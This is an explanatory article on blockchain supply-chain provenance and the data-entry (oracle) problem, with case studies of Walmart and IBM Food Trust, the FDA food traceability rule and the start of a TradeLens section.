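# Blockchain supply-chain provenance projects and the data-entry problem

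## What a tamper-evident ledger can and cannot show about physical goods

In blockchain provenance projects, the companies that handle a product use a shared database to record its provenance, meaning where it came from and whose hands it passed through. From about 2016, retailers, shipping lines, diamond firms and technology companies built such systems, hoping that the technology behind Bitcoin would let buyers rely on records made by sellers they had never met. Several have closed, while others still run.

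A blockchain, or ledger, is a shared record in which each batch of entries carries a cryptographic link to the batch before it, so people who hold a copy can detect later changes. This makes the record tamper-evident, but the ledger cannot check whether an entry about a physical thing is true when someone makes it, or whether it stays true while the thing travels. This is the data-entry problem, which computer scientists mostly call the oracle problem. An oracle is any person or sensor that feeds outside facts into a ledger. The problem is not limited to food and diamonds. Smugglers of AI chips, for example, have passed inspections with replica servers.

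### How an entry gets onto the ledger

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, dates the idea of chained records to 1991, when a signed chain of information served to show that nobody had changed any document in a collection. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, let strangers jointly maintain such a chain without a central keeper.

Anyone may join Bitcoin, but companies tracking goods have more often chosen a permissioned ledger, which a company or consortium runs and only approved organisations may read or write to. Hyperledger Fabric is a widely used software package for this. Androulaki, Barger and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperledger Fabric*, counted more than 400 prototypes, trials and working systems built on it, for uses including food safety, trade logistics and diamond provenance.

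Suppose a fruit exporter records lot 881, 20 tonnes of mangoes from a named farm, on a Fabric network. The network's membership service has already enrolled the exporter and tied its name to a private key and a public key. The exporter signs the entry by computing a number from the private key and the entry's text. Only someone with the private key can produce this signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

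The signed entry then goes to the endorsers, computers belonging to certain member companies. Each endorser runs an agreed program against its own copy of the current records, notes which records the program read and which it would change, and signs the result if the rules allow the entry. A policy fixed in advance sets how many endorsers must sign. *Blockchain Machine* (2021) gives "2-out-of-3 orgs" as an example. A separate ordering service puts the approved entries in sequence and groups them into blocks without interpreting them. Every member's computer receives each block and checks for itself that enough endorsers signed and that the records the program read have not changed since then. An entry that fails this last check has no effect, though Fabric keeps it in the history, as *Should my Blockchain Learn to Drive?* (2024) describes.

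Each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a larger body of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice find other data that produce the same one. If someone edits an old block so that lot 881 weighs 25 tonnes, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block. The forger could recompute every later block too, but the new chain would still disagree with the copies at the other companies.

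### What this proves

The finished entry shows that somebody holding the exporter's key made this statement, that it was recorded after certain entries and before others, that the required members' computers approved it, and that nobody has changed it since without leaving a mismatch between copies. This is useful when companies disagree about who told whom what, although each of these assurances is a little weaker than it sounds.

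A signature on a ledger entry identifies the key that signed it. Yaga and colleagues point out that a blockchain cannot itself connect keys to people. On a permissioned ledger, the membership service links a key to a company when it enrols the company, and it can link them wrongly. Someone who steals an exporter's key can also produce the same signature as the exporter. The order of entries is more reliable than their timestamps, because someone could change the clock on a computer that orders the entries.

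Yaga and colleagues do not accept the usual word "immutable". The owner or consortium behind a permissioned ledger can legitimately replace any number of blocks, and an administrator may be able to rewrite history alone, depending on the set-up. Protection therefore depends on independent members keeping and comparing their own copies. Jabbari and Kaminsky (2018) conclude in *Blockchain and Supply Chain Management* that if everyone must trust the party that admits members, that party could simply run an ordinary database. This probably goes too far where the members are rivals. A retailer with its own full copy can catch the operator changing an old entry, whereas a customer of somebody else's database generally cannot.

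The approval step is the easiest to misread. Other members' computers endorse a record after checking that it came from a permitted key, has the right form and fits the earlier entries, which does not require anyone to look at the mangoes. Matt Higginson, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told the trade publication Supply Chain Dive that the consensus procedure verifies who provided the data, "but not the 'what'".

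### Coins and mangoes

People hoped a ledger could verify goods largely because it had worked for money, but money can exist entirely as ledger entries and goods cannot. If a coin were a digital file, its owner could copy it and send the same coin to two shops, and each would believe it had been paid. Bitcoin solved this double-spending problem by making the coin an entry in a record of who holds what. Every participant can keep that record and, as *A Decision Framework for Blockchain Adoption* (2022) explains, can work out independently who has enough coins to spend. Once the owner has paid the first shop, the balance is gone and the network rejects the second payment. Changing the record is the payment, so the record does not need to be checked against anything outside it.

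Handing over a crate of mangoes and recording the handover are separate acts, and people can do either without the other. The ledger can stop an exporter from transferring the entry for lot 881 to two buyers, but it can't stop the exporter from sending the first buyer a different crate. Double spending in Bitcoin's sense can't happen to a physical mango, because two buyers can't both hold the same one. But a mango's description can be applied to a different mango, a problem Bitcoin doesn't have because bitcoins exist only as records on the ledger.

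*A Decision Framework for Blockchain Adoption* gives an example from cold storage. The company holding a frozen product is normally the one that measures its temperature. The other companies on the ledger do not have the product, so they cannot repeat the measurement, even if they all keep a copy of it.

### How records and goods come apart

False data enters a ledger most simply when a producer signs a statement it knows to be false. Honest mistakes do the same damage to the record, such as when a clerk picks the wrong lot number or a scale needs recalibrating. Higginson cited an industry estimate that 35% to 40% of all supply-chain data are faulty. If that is anywhere near right, error may matter as much as fraud.

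Another problem is substitution, in which someone replaces the recorded item with another and leaves the record unchanged. Jabbari and Kaminsky imagine a factory that truthfully records buying a hundred tonnes of grade A olives. Anyone with access to the warehouse can still swap the olives for worse ones, even though nobody can delete the entry. Sensors do not necessarily help. In another of their examples, a criminal moves the temperature sensor from a refrigerated truck to a small box kept at a constant temperature, so the ledger records acceptable readings while the food spoils.

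How easy substitution is depends on the binding, which is whatever ties the physical item to its record, such as a label, a seal, a measured property or a secret key inside a chip. A weak binding also allows many items to share one record. A counterfeiter can photograph the barcode on a genuine medicine box and print it on any number of fakes, and customers who scan them will all see the genuine box's history. Makers of some manufactured parts can stamp a cryptographic key into the part itself, but Higginson considered tomatoes much harder to tie to a record.

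Finally, goods and events may never reach the ledger. A complete record would need somebody or something to report every movement of every item. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) observes that a company is unlikely to upload a fact that would harm its image. An auditor reading the ledger cannot tell an uneventful journey from one where the driver did not report a breakdown.

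### A farm with a bad harvest

For example, a mango farm certified to sell up to 100 tonnes a season as organic might harvest only 70. It could buy 30 tonnes of uncertified mangoes from a neighbour who is not on the ledger, mix them in, and record a harvest of 100 tonnes. Checking the recorded harvest against the certified limit would not reveal the substitution.

The farm signs the entry with its own key, so the signature is valid. The endorsers' program looks up the certificate, compares 100 tonnes with the limit of 100, and approves the entry. The block containing the entry gets a correct hash, and every member stores an identical copy. The farm then sells 60 tonnes to one exporter and 40 to another. The program applies a quantity balance, which checks that no party passes on more of a good than it recorded producing or receiving. The farm recorded 100 tonnes in and 100 out, so its sales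 pass. The exporters' sales will also pass if they sell on no more than 60 and 40 tonnes respectively. All the checks work as designed, but none of them detects that 30% of the mangoes recorded as organic are not organic.

Suppose the farm instead buys 60 tonnes from the neighbour and tries to record 130. The endorsers' program rejects the entry because it exceeds the limit of 100. If the farm records 100 and then tries to sell 130, the quantity balance blocks the last 30. The farm also cannot promise the full 100 tonnes to each of two exporters, as it might have done if each exporter had kept separate books. The permission to sell 100 tonnes as organic exists only as an entry in a record, so the ledger can prevent the farm from using it twice, just as a blockchain can prevent someone from spending a coin twice.

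A ledger can therefore limit fraud without detecting any. The most a farm can fraudulently add is the permitted quantity minus its true harvest. That is 30 tonnes here, but it would be 5 if the farm had picked 95 and 60 if it had picked only 40. Farmers can cheat most in bad years, when they also have the most reason to. If the certifier used satellite images to estimate the farm's yield more accurately and set this season's limit at 75 tonnes, the farm could add only 5. That improvement would come from the images, which a certifier with an ordinary database could use just as well.

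Trade outside the ledger also limits what it can show. Jabbari and Kaminsky note that if all trade in olives and oil went through one ledger, analysts could compare a mill's inputs with its outputs and catch it blending in cheaper oil. But mills can buy and sell elsewhere, so the comparison covers only recorded trade and becomes more reliable as more of the market joins.

Companies may resist giving a shared ledger the figures this requires, since purchase volumes reveal a good deal about a business. Some forms of encryption partly solve this problem by letting a computer add encrypted numbers without reading them. Members can then confirm that a wholesaler sold no more than it bought while the amounts stay secret. This checks only the arithmetic, so it does not show whether a harvest figure is true.

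### Does a permanent lie deter the liar?

Defenders of these systems reasonably answer that the farm has signed a false statement that it can neither withdraw nor deny. Nigel Gopie, marketing leader for IBM Blockchain, described to Supply Chain Dive "a digital trail leading back to each participant's door". If the original author corrects an entry, the earlier version stays visible to the other members, and the network can expel a member for false entries. A farmer who understands this may decide that the extra 30 tonnes are not worth the risk.

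Signed, permanent records can deter fraud when someone is likely to discover it later. Suppose that passing off the 30 tonnes earns the farm an extra $6,000 and that losing its certificate would cost it $60,000. A farmer who cares only about money will cheat unless the chance of punishment is above 10%. To punish the farm, someone must discover the fraud and trace it to the farm. If investigators using old paper records could trace only half of the frauds they discovered, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20% to deter the farmer. Signed, permanent records that let them trace every discovered fraud would lower that threshold to 10%. But if nobody ever tests the fruit or visits the orchard, the chance of discovery is close to zero, and even perfect records won't deter fraud.

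False entries are discovered through evidence from outside the ledger, and some kinds are more likely to be discovered than others. Contaminated food makes people ill, which prompts an investigation, but an uncertified mango sold as certified tastes the same and is eaten within a week. Even when a falsehood is discovered, the ledger may not show who was responsible. If a laboratory finds pesticide on a mango in a shop, the ledger lists the farm, the exporter and the importer, any of whom could have switched the fruit. A farmer who recorded a false figure can also claim that the scales were inaccurate.

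*The blockchain panopticon to secure the beef supply chain*, from the Queensland University of Technology, compares mutual monitoring on a ledger to the panopticon, an imagined prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. The model works only if everyone has reason to suspect they are being watched and fears the consequences. Certifiers and regulators can create that fear. In *Verifying Supply Chain Data*, an article for the Institute of Food Technologists, food-traceability researcher Thomas Burke observes that a certifier can withdraw its certificate and that falsifying data for a government agency may break the law. Burke also repeats a trade joke that blockchain turns a lie into a verified lie. The ledger cannot show how many farms or crates inspectors must sample to make the threat credible.

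### Agreement in place of truth

Some researchers have tried to improve the entries themselves. Powell, Foth and colleagues (2022), in *Garbage in garbage out*, studied BeefLedger, a project that combined a ledger with sensors to follow beef exported from Australia to China. They warned that data on a blockchain "may simply be immutable garbage". They proposed aiming for "common knowledge" instead of absolute truth. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. In practice this means a record that the parties jointly accept as the basis for their dealings. The researchers would design the rules and rewards so that people in the chain have reason to behave well, which makes the data a guide to future conduct as well as a log of the past.

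In one version of joint signing that BeefLedger tried, an owner who acquired cattle would scan their ear tags, and other members would have to approve the record before it counted. *Integrating On-chain and Off-chain Governance for Supply Chain Transparency and Integrity* (Cao, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a working demonstration of joint signing for an Australian beef chain, but leaves practical use with the chain's companies to a later stage. Joint signing can add information when the signer has seen the goods and would lose money if the record were false. For example, a feedlot that weighs cattle on arrival and pays by the kilogram has a financial reason to object if the seller exaggerates, but a buyer who would also profit from a false label lacks that reason.

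BeefLedger's *What is the Community Attestation Protocol?* describes the other version, which opened the judgement to the whole network. The proposer of a record pays a fee and may attach documents, photographs or video. For 24 hours, any member can pay a separate voting fee and vote secretly to affirm or reject the record. Voters in the majority get their fees back and split all of the minority's fees plus 75% of the proposer's fee. BeefLedger keeps the remaining 25%. The result adds a comment to the record but cannot undo the record itself.

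Suppose a proposer pays a fee of 20 tokens and ten voters stake 2 each. If eight affirm the claim and two reject it, the eight share 15 tokens from the proposer and 4 from the losers, a profit of nearly 2.4 each, and the two lose their stakes. A voter who rejected the claim after visiting the farm and finding no cattle there would lose 2 tokens despite being right. The rule rewards people for predicting how others will vote, which favours the truth only if most voters can see it. Mueller-Frank and Xiong (2025), in *On the Robustness of Blockchain-Based Oracle Mechanisms*, note that earlier analyses of such voting assumed the real state of the world was common knowledge among the reporters, and they examine what happens when this is only nearly true. Strangers judging a herd from photographs are much further from common knowledge than the cases they examine.

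Powell and colleagues drew a theoretical argument from one project and reported no measured fall in false entries. Trading partners who accept the same figures have fewer disputes, but they can all be wrong about whether the beef came from the recorded animal.

### Testing the goods

The alternative to relying on recorded figures is to measure the goods themselves. *Secure Blockchain-Based Supply Chain Management with Verifiable Digital Twins* (Botta, Fusco and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a dairy that makes mozzarella from the milk of Italian buffalo. A public ledger of herd size and output would expose implausibly high production, but if a virus struck the herd, the dairy could make up the shortfall with cow's milk and its figures would still be believable.

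The design gives each good a digital twin, an entry with a unique code, a current owner and a list of events. The program on the ledger enforces three rules: only the owner can transfer a good, nobody can transfer an item separately while it is inside a recorded package, and when a manufacturer turns olives into oil, the entries for the olives become unusable. The design also includes a device called a fingerprint scanner. Someone first trains it on samples of a category, such as buffalo mozzarella, to obtain a biochemical profile. Any company with a scanner can then test a cheese against the profile and record the result with the device's identity. The ledger rejects results from devices that the issuer has withdrawn.

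A shop that receives the cheese can test it directly, so the shop no longer depends on the dairy's word or on other members' votes.

Botta and colleagues also prove their system secure. They describe an ideal system in which a trustworthy party keeps the list of goods and events, and show that an attacker can do no more harm in the real system than in the ideal one, so long as nobody can forge signatures. The proof assumes a correct scanner, a sound ledger, an honest authority to enrol members, an honest issuer of scanners, supervised training, and hardware that nobody can tamper with undetected. The researchers suggest spreading enrolment and issuing among several parties to reduce the trust placed in each. Even in the ideal system, an enrolled producer can create an entry for a cheese that does not exist, although the theorem guarantees that nobody else can do so in the producer's name.

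The scanner's "fingerprint" identifies an item's category rather than the individual item, so a dishonest seller could scan a genuine cheese and file the result under another cheese's code. The buyer's own test would detect this if the other cheese contained cow's milk, but testing might not reveal any problem with the mangoes. If the neighbour grows the same variety in the same soil and did not spray this year, the 30 tonnes differ from the other 70 only in their paperwork, which no instrument can measure. Someone would have to count the fruit on the trees or find the neighbour's invoice to detect the substitution.

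## Food: Walmart and IBM Food Trust

Walmart began with a simpler question than whether a mango is organic, which a ledger may be unable to show. It wanted to know quickly which farm a packet of fruit had come from, so that it could take the right packets off its shelves if people fell ill. In trials with IBM in 2016 and 2017, Walmart cut the time for one such search from nearly seven days to 2.2 seconds, a figure that blockchain advocates have repeated ever since. The trials grew into IBM Food Trust, a permissioned ledger for the food industry that IBM launched in 2018. In May 2025, IBM stopped selling the product family that included it.

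### Spinach and pork

In 2006, spinach contaminated with E. coli made people ill in the United States. According to Kamath's *Food Traceability on Blockchain* (2018), health officials took almost two weeks to trace the contamination to one supplier, one day's production and one lot number, which identifies a batch of food that a producer handles together. Meanwhile, shops removed all spinach, including spinach from growers unconnected to the outbreak. Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's vice president of food safety, said in an interview carried by InApps that spinach suppliers needed six or seven years to win back sales and trust.

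The search was slow because each company generally knew only its own supplier and its own customer. An investigator had to use the shop's records to find the distributor, then the distributor's records to find its supplier, and so on back to the farm. American law required only this "one step forward, one step back" record-keeping, and it exempted farms and restaurants. Officials had similar difficulty in 2017, when they took almost three weeks to trace Salmonella in papayas to a single farm in Mexico.

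Walmart had a different problem in China. In 2011, officials in Chongqing closed 13 of its shops, accusing them of selling ordinary pork as organic. Walmart later recalled donkey meat that contained fox. Faster tracing would not have helped in these cases because the labels were false.

In October 2016, Walmart opened a food-safety centre in Beijing and announced two pilots with IBM, one for sliced mangoes sold in the United States and one for pork sold in China.

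### Who entered what

LF Decentralized Trust's *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain* gives the fullest account of how the pilots worked. LF Decentralized Trust is the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Hyperledger Fabric, the software Walmart used, so it has an interest in a favorable account. Kamath's study is not fully independent either, since IBM is a paying member of the organization that funded it and arranged Kamath's conversations with IBM and Walmart. Both sources are useful on the design of the pilots, but not as neutral tests of the results.

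IBM wrote the programs that ran on the ledger. Walmart's engineers designed the application with IBM and connected it to Walmart's business systems. GS1, which sets barcode standards, helped them decide which facts to record. Suppliers put new labels on their goods and uploaded their data through a web page.

For every shipment, suppliers had to give a lot number, a pack date, the quantity and its unit, a purchase order number and shipment identifiers. They could also add carton serial numbers, a pallet number, the harvest date, and codes for the buyer and the supplier. One company's records were connected to the next mainly by the lot number. Because even carton numbers were optional, the pilot in practice traced lots, although Kamath writes that blockchain allows tracing of individual items.

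Walmart's later account, *In Wake of Romaine E. coli Scare, Walmart Deploys Blockchain* (Smith, 2018), describes the first steps for leafy greens. Farm workers record the harvest with a handheld device, and the supplier's packing house records what it packs. The packing house may wash, slice and bag lettuce from several fields, so its staff must also record which harvests went into which bags. A Walmart distribution centre then receives the cases and sends them to shops. Walmart's systems presumably supplied the records for those two steps, because they already tracked orders and deliveries.

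The shop is a weak point in any such chain. The barcode a cashier usually scans identifies the brand and product, and is the same on every packet of that product. To trace a packet to a farm, someone also needs the lot number, which is on a label the shopper may have thrown away.

### What took 2.2 seconds

The packaging company IFCO recounts a story that in December 2016 Yiannas bought a packet of sliced mangoes at a Walmart store, asked his team where they had come from and started a timer. The team worked by phone, fax and email, according to Babson Thought & Action, and took 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes to answer. Once the suppliers' records were on the ledger, Walmart could do the same kind of trace in 2.2 seconds.

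That is about 266,000 times faster, but the two timings covered different work. When Yiannas started the timer, the records were scattered among several companies, and his team had to find them and wait for replies. Before the second test, suppliers had entered their records in a common system, so the 2.2 seconds covered only the query.

Entering the data takes time too, and companies must do it for every lot because nobody knows in advance which one will be contaminated. A packing house that handles 6,000 lots a year and spends five minutes recording each would spend 500 hours a year on data entry. This might still be worthwhile. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) cites an estimate that a single romaine lettuce outbreak in 2018 and 2019 cost between $276 million and $343 million. But the comparison should include the time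 spent entering data, which the famous figure omits.

The figure also doesn't measure accuracy. For example, a slicing plant might buy lot 881 from one farm and lot 882 from another, and tip both onto the same cutting line. If a clerk records the packets as coming only from lot 881, a query will return only the first farm within seconds. To measure accuracy, Walmart would have needed to trace packets whose origins observers had established independently, and count how often the system identified the right farm.

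Mistakes like this matter more when a retailer relies on the records to narrow a recall. If lot 882 carried Salmonella and went into 5,000 packets, but the records linked it to only 4,800, a recall based on those records would leave 200 contaminated packets on sale. Removing every mango from sale, as shops did with spinach in 2006, would waste a lot of good fruit but would also remove those 200 packets.

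Real investigations are also harder than tracing one known packet. Officials usually start with sick people who ate many foods in different places, and must work out which food they had in common. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, two restaurants and a grocery shop bought from a network of 15 growers, packers and distributors. One restaurant's records lead to two growers, and officials have to trace the other two outlets as well to see that one of those growers supplied all three.

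Officials need to know which foods to look up before fast queries can help them compare these routes. By April 2026, US officials had not identified the contaminated food in at least 10 of the more than 50 outbreaks they had investigated since 2024.

### How much did the blockchain contribute?

An ordinary database containing the same entries would probably have returned the result about as quickly. The signatures and hashes don't speed up the search. A computer on a Fabric network keeps the current records in a conventional database beside the chain, and a query normally reads from that database.

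Earlier pilots provide evidence on what made tracing slow. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the Institute of Food Technologists to run pilots in which investigators traced tomatoes and the ingredients of processed foods. More than 100 organisations took part. The Congressional Research Service reports that many existing company systems could easily support some tracing. The difficulties came from gaps in communication and the lack of a common vocabulary and standard record-keeping requirements.

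Walmart's pilot dealt with these same problems by getting suppliers to digitise their records and agree on a list of fields. These changes probably produced most of the gain in speed. Measuring their exact share would require running the same trial on an ordinary database, which would have been a simple and useful control.

Yiannas also told LF Decentralized Trust that Walmart's earlier tracing systems "never scaled" because they were centralised databases. On this view, competing companies would be more willing to join a shared ledger than to send their records to a database that one of them owned. This is a reasonable argument about participation, but the mango trial could not test it because Walmart, as the customer, could ask its suppliers to take part whatever the technology.

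In an outbreak, a supplier that learns its lettuce is under suspicion has a reason to change its shipping records. The ledger has a clear advantage here because other companies' copies would expose the change. When the supplier first enters a lot, it usually doesn't know that anyone will fall ill, so it has little reason to lie about where the lettuce is going. For food-safety tracing, the data-entry problem is therefore more often mistakes and missing records than fraud.

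### A certificate for pork

The data-entry problem was harder in the pork pilot, because sellers can profit from a false claim about meat. Kamath describes pigs with barcoded tags, cameras in slaughterhouses, and delivery trucks with temperature sensors and satellite positioning. A code on the finished package linked to an electronic certificate that could include the farm, batch number, processing data and storage temperatures. According to InApps, the pilot digitised documents including farm inspection reports and livestock quarantine certificates.

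An uploaded quarantine certificate has the same protection as any other ledger entry, so a supplier cannot quietly replace it after a complaint. Uploading the certificate also saves an inspector from searching through paper.

Uploading a certificate does not show that it is genuine, because a supplier can scan a forged document as easily as a real one. The issuing authority could solve this by signing certificates with its own key, which a forger would then need to steal. The signature would still not show that the official had inspected the pigs.

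The certificate must also belong to the meat in the package. While a pig is alive, its ear tag links it to its record. At the slaughterhouse, workers remove the head and cut up the carcass, and someone has to transfer the pig's identity to a hook, then a tray, then a printed label. A worker can mix up the meat at any of these steps, and a dishonest company can put uncertified meat into certified packaging. Cameras may record the switch, but someone has to watch the footage and notice it.

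A quantity balance would cap the amount of meat sold under each certificate, but the company could still replace some of the certified meat with cheaper pork.

In the Chongqing case, the alleged false labelling happened in Walmart's own shops. A perfect record from farm to shop would not have prevented an employee from putting an organic label on ordinary pork. LF Decentralized Trust credits the uploaded certificates with "bringing more trust" to the Chinese pork trade, but it does not report the number of false labels before and after the pilot, which would show whether buyers' trust was justified.

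### From pilot to requirement

In August 2017, Walmart and IBM brought other large companies into the project, including Unilever, Nestlé and Dole, as Fortune (2017) reported. Kroger, a competing supermarket chain, also joined. IBM opened Food Trust to general use in October 2018. Members could trace products and upload documents such as audit reports, and they controlled which other members could see their data.

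On 24 September 2018, Walmart wrote to its suppliers of fresh leafy greens, such as lettuce and spinach, requiring them to make their products traceable to the farm on the blockchain within a year. Earlier that year, health officials had told Americans to avoid romaine lettuce from Yuma, Arizona, but the bags in shops did not say where the lettuce had grown. Yiannas said that a customer might one day scan a bag and "know with certainty where it came from", though the scan would only show which farm the supplier had recorded.

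Walmart did not treat the ledger as proof that food was safe. Its leafy-green suppliers would still need certification against a recognised food-safety standard (Walmart, 2018). Tracing does not prevent problems such as dirty water or a broken refrigerator, but an auditor who visits a packing house can find them.

The French supermarket group Carrefour, which also joined Food Trust in 2018, put more emphasis on shoppers. It had started that year with free-range chicken, printing a QR code on the package that customers could scan to read about the farm and how the bird was raised. Ledger Insights reported that Carrefour later extended its blockchain programme to textiles.

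This tells customers more than an ordinary label does, but it does not let them check what they are told. Shoppers see a web page of information the brand has chosen to share, and usually have no copy of the ledger to compare it with. Someone who distrusts Carrefour's label has little more reason to trust its web page, although a detailed false claim on a permanent record may be riskier for the company than a vague slogan.

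### Did Walmart pause the programme?

The World Economic Forum's *This is how blockchain can keep your food safe* (2019) reports that some suppliers kept paper records, others used Excel, and the largest had software that managed the whole business. Walmart's spokesperson said that suppliers needed only to learn how to upload data, and that IBM would help them get started. However, a farm that kept its harvest records in a notebook also had to change how people worked in the field.

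Many small and medium-sized suppliers, mostly farmers, struggled to join, according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice* summarises. In the four years after the programme began in 2018, Walmart added only one more item. It had planned to move much faster. SupplyChainBrain's *Walmart, Sam's Club Start Mandating Suppliers Use IBM Blockchain* (2018) reports that in September 2018 Yiannas expected similar requirements for other fresh fruit and vegetables within a year.

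LF Decentralized Trust reported that Walmart could trace more than 25 products from five suppliers, including yogurt, chicken and baby food. That figure probably measures something different from the count of one. It covers products Walmart could trace with a handful of cooperating companies, while the single addition seems to refer to the programme that began with leafy greens. Tracing one supplier's yogurt is much easier than getting every lettuce farmer to send records.

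By the end of 2022, Walmart appears to have slowed the programme severely but not stopped it. The PYMNTS headline has encouraged the belief that Walmart paused the programme, but the article itself describes no pause. It reports slow expansion and adds that staff could still trace the covered produce in a few seconds.

Food Trust's later history is less clear. IBM had placed it inside a larger product, the Supply Chain Intelligence Suite, which went on sale in September 2021. IBM withdrew the suite from sale on 14 May 2025. New customers can no longer order it, but the withdrawal does not by itself end the service for existing ones. IBM's terms provide support until a customer's contract ends or IBM withdraws the service, and the company's product-lifecycle page, updated in February 2026, lists no shutdown date.

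Food Trust also reached customers through a joint product sold by IBM and the food-software company iFoodDS. Food Safety Magazine reported that the product let companies share data on the Food Trust network and meet new US record-keeping rules. It depended on IBM's suite, so the withdrawal puts its future in doubt too. Some existing contracts may still keep the network running, but there is no firm public evidence that the network remains active, or that Walmart or Carrefour still sends it data.

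Walmart is investing in other ways to track food. It plans to deploy 90 million battery-free sensor tags from Wiliot by the end of 2026 (Inklebarger, 2026, *Walmart to deploy 90 million Wiliot IoT tags by end of 2026*). The tags can report the temperature of perishable food without a worker typing it in. This should reduce missing and mistyped entries, though somebody must still attach each tag to the right goods. This plan does not mean that Walmart has abandoned Food Trust, since a company could use both.

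### The US traceability rule

The US government has instead required companies to keep better records, leaving the choice of technology to them. Section 204 of the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act directed the FDA to write record-keeping rules for high-risk foods. The FDA published the final rule, which the industry calls FSMA 204, in November 2022. It covers foods such as leafy greens, melons, soft cheeses, shell eggs and some seafood.

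The rule requires the company that first packs a food to assign it a traceability lot code, and later companies to keep that code in their records as they ship and receive the food. If a company transforms the food, for example by cutting several lots of lettuce into a salad mix, it assigns a new code and records which lots it used. Investigators can then look for the same code in the records of several restaurants instead of tracing the food back from each one step by step.

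The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* does not require a blockchain. It accepts paper or electronic records, and Congress specifically told the FDA not to prescribe particular record-keeping technologies. During an outbreak, most companies must be able to send the FDA a sortable spreadsheet within 24 hours of a request.

A 24-hour response is much slower than a 2.2-second one, but it would have saved Yiannas's team 5.8 of the 6.8 days that the paper search took. A real investigation could take longer, because the 24-hour limit applies to each request and officials may have to question several companies in turn.

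Companies originally had until 20 January 2026 to comply. In August 2025, the FDA proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028, in *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025). One reason the FDA gave was that even well-prepared companies depended on accurate data from partners who might not be ready. Congress then barred the agency from enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. The FDA still describes the new compliance date as a proposal on its own page, although some accounts treat it as final.

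Congress also told the FDA to look for more flexibility in its lot-tracking requirement. At a public meeting in June 2026, companies raised the problems of mixed lots and broken shipping cases, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A distributor may open two cases of lettuce from different lots and send a restaurant half of each. Unless a worker records both lot codes, the distributor's record for that restaurant will be wrong or incomplete, whether it is in a spreadsheet or on a blockchain.

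The issue became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when the parasite Cyclospora sickened more than 20,000 people in an outbreak linked to lettuce served at Taco Bell restaurants. Investigators took weeks to trace the food. Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, attributes much of the delay to a probable gap in lot codes between packer and restaurant. Marler represents many of the victims and is campaigning for the rule, so is not a neutral source, but the explanation fits the weakness that the 2011 pilots identified. Beach (2026), in *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*, reported that the Safe Food Coalition asked Congress in August to end the rule's delay.

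The FDA is meanwhile considering a narrower rule, and plans guidance that would exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million, according to *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026). The existing rule already exempts the smallest shops and restaurants. Each exemption saves a small business work, but it can also remove the last record connecting a sick customer to a specific lot of food.

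As of early December 2026, Congress had until the 11th to replace a temporary funding law. Marler wants the replacement to drop the instruction to loosen lot tracking, arguing that the lot code is the only part of the rule that makes an investigation faster.

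## Container shipping: TradeLens

In the summer of 2016, a few months before Walmart announced its mango pilot, IBM began a blockchain trial with Maersk, a Danish company that was then the world's largest container carrier. They traced a container of flowers (Hackett, 2018). The trial grew into TradeLens, a permissioned ledger for container shipping that opened in 2018 and closed in early 2023. Walmart had wanted to trace goods back to a farm, whereas Maersk mainly wanted to replace the paper documents that accompany a container, and a ledger is better suited to some of those documents than to tracing mangoes.

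### The papers behind one container

Suppose a Brazilian exporter sells 320 bags of coffee to a roaster in Hamburg. The exporter books space on a ship, packs the bags into a container and closes the doors with a numbered seal. It then sends the carrier a description of the cargo, which the carrier uses to write the bill of lading. A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, may do much of this work.

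| Document | Who produces it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice and packing list | Exporter | Roaster, customs, banks |
| Shipping instruction | Exporter or forwarder | Carrier |
| Bill of lading | Carrier | Exporter, then usually the banks, then the roaster, who returns it to the carrier to collect the coffee |
| Plant-health certificate | Brazilian authority | Authority at the destination |
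| Letter of credit (a promise to pay once the papers are in order) | Roaster's bank | Exporter and its bank |
| Customs declarations | Exporter and roaster, or their brokers | Customs in each country |

*Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 40 organisations can share data about a single shipment. The study draws on 24 interviews from 2018 to 2021, mostly with people at TradeLens, its owners and its members, so it is stronger evidence about the platform's design than about its benefits.

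One of those members, the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, said that some customs offices accept a stamp only in black ink. If the shipper uses blue, officials hold the container at the port, where storage costs $150 a day, until a new bill of lading arrives by post.

### What TradeLens collected

TradeLens gathered events and documents. An event was a short report that something had happened to a container, such as a truck delivering it to a terminal, a crane loading it or customs clearing it. Each company normally knows only its own part of the journey, such as when the ship sailed (the carrier) or when the container came through the gate (the terminal). TradeLens joined these reports into one timeline that the exporter and the roaster could both follow.

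Large companies linked their computer systems to the platform, and small ones could use a web page. The head of one terminal company told Jovanovic and colleagues that a single connection to TradeLens would replace separate connections to 15 customers. The saving grows with the number of companies. Ten carriers and 600 terminals would need up to 6,000 links to connect directly, but only 610 to connect through a shared platform. A shared platform would offer this saving with or without a blockchain.

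A company's role and the type of data determined what it could see, according to TradeLens' *Solution Brief* (2021). For instance, a bank might see documents about the sale, while a trucking company saw only information about the transport.

TradeLens's ledger ran on Hyperledger Fabric, the same software Walmart used. Jovanovic and colleagues explain that each document was stored on a single computer, and only its hash went on the ledger. The hash would expose a later change to a packing list, but nobody can rebuild a document from its hash. If that computer lost the packing list, the ledger could show only that the list had existed.

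Participating carriers could run a computer that kept a copy of the ledger and helped approve entries. IBM's software gave each carrier a separate channel, which kept its customers' data away from rival carriers. This also left fewer companies able to notice a changed record, because companies outside a channel could not see its data.

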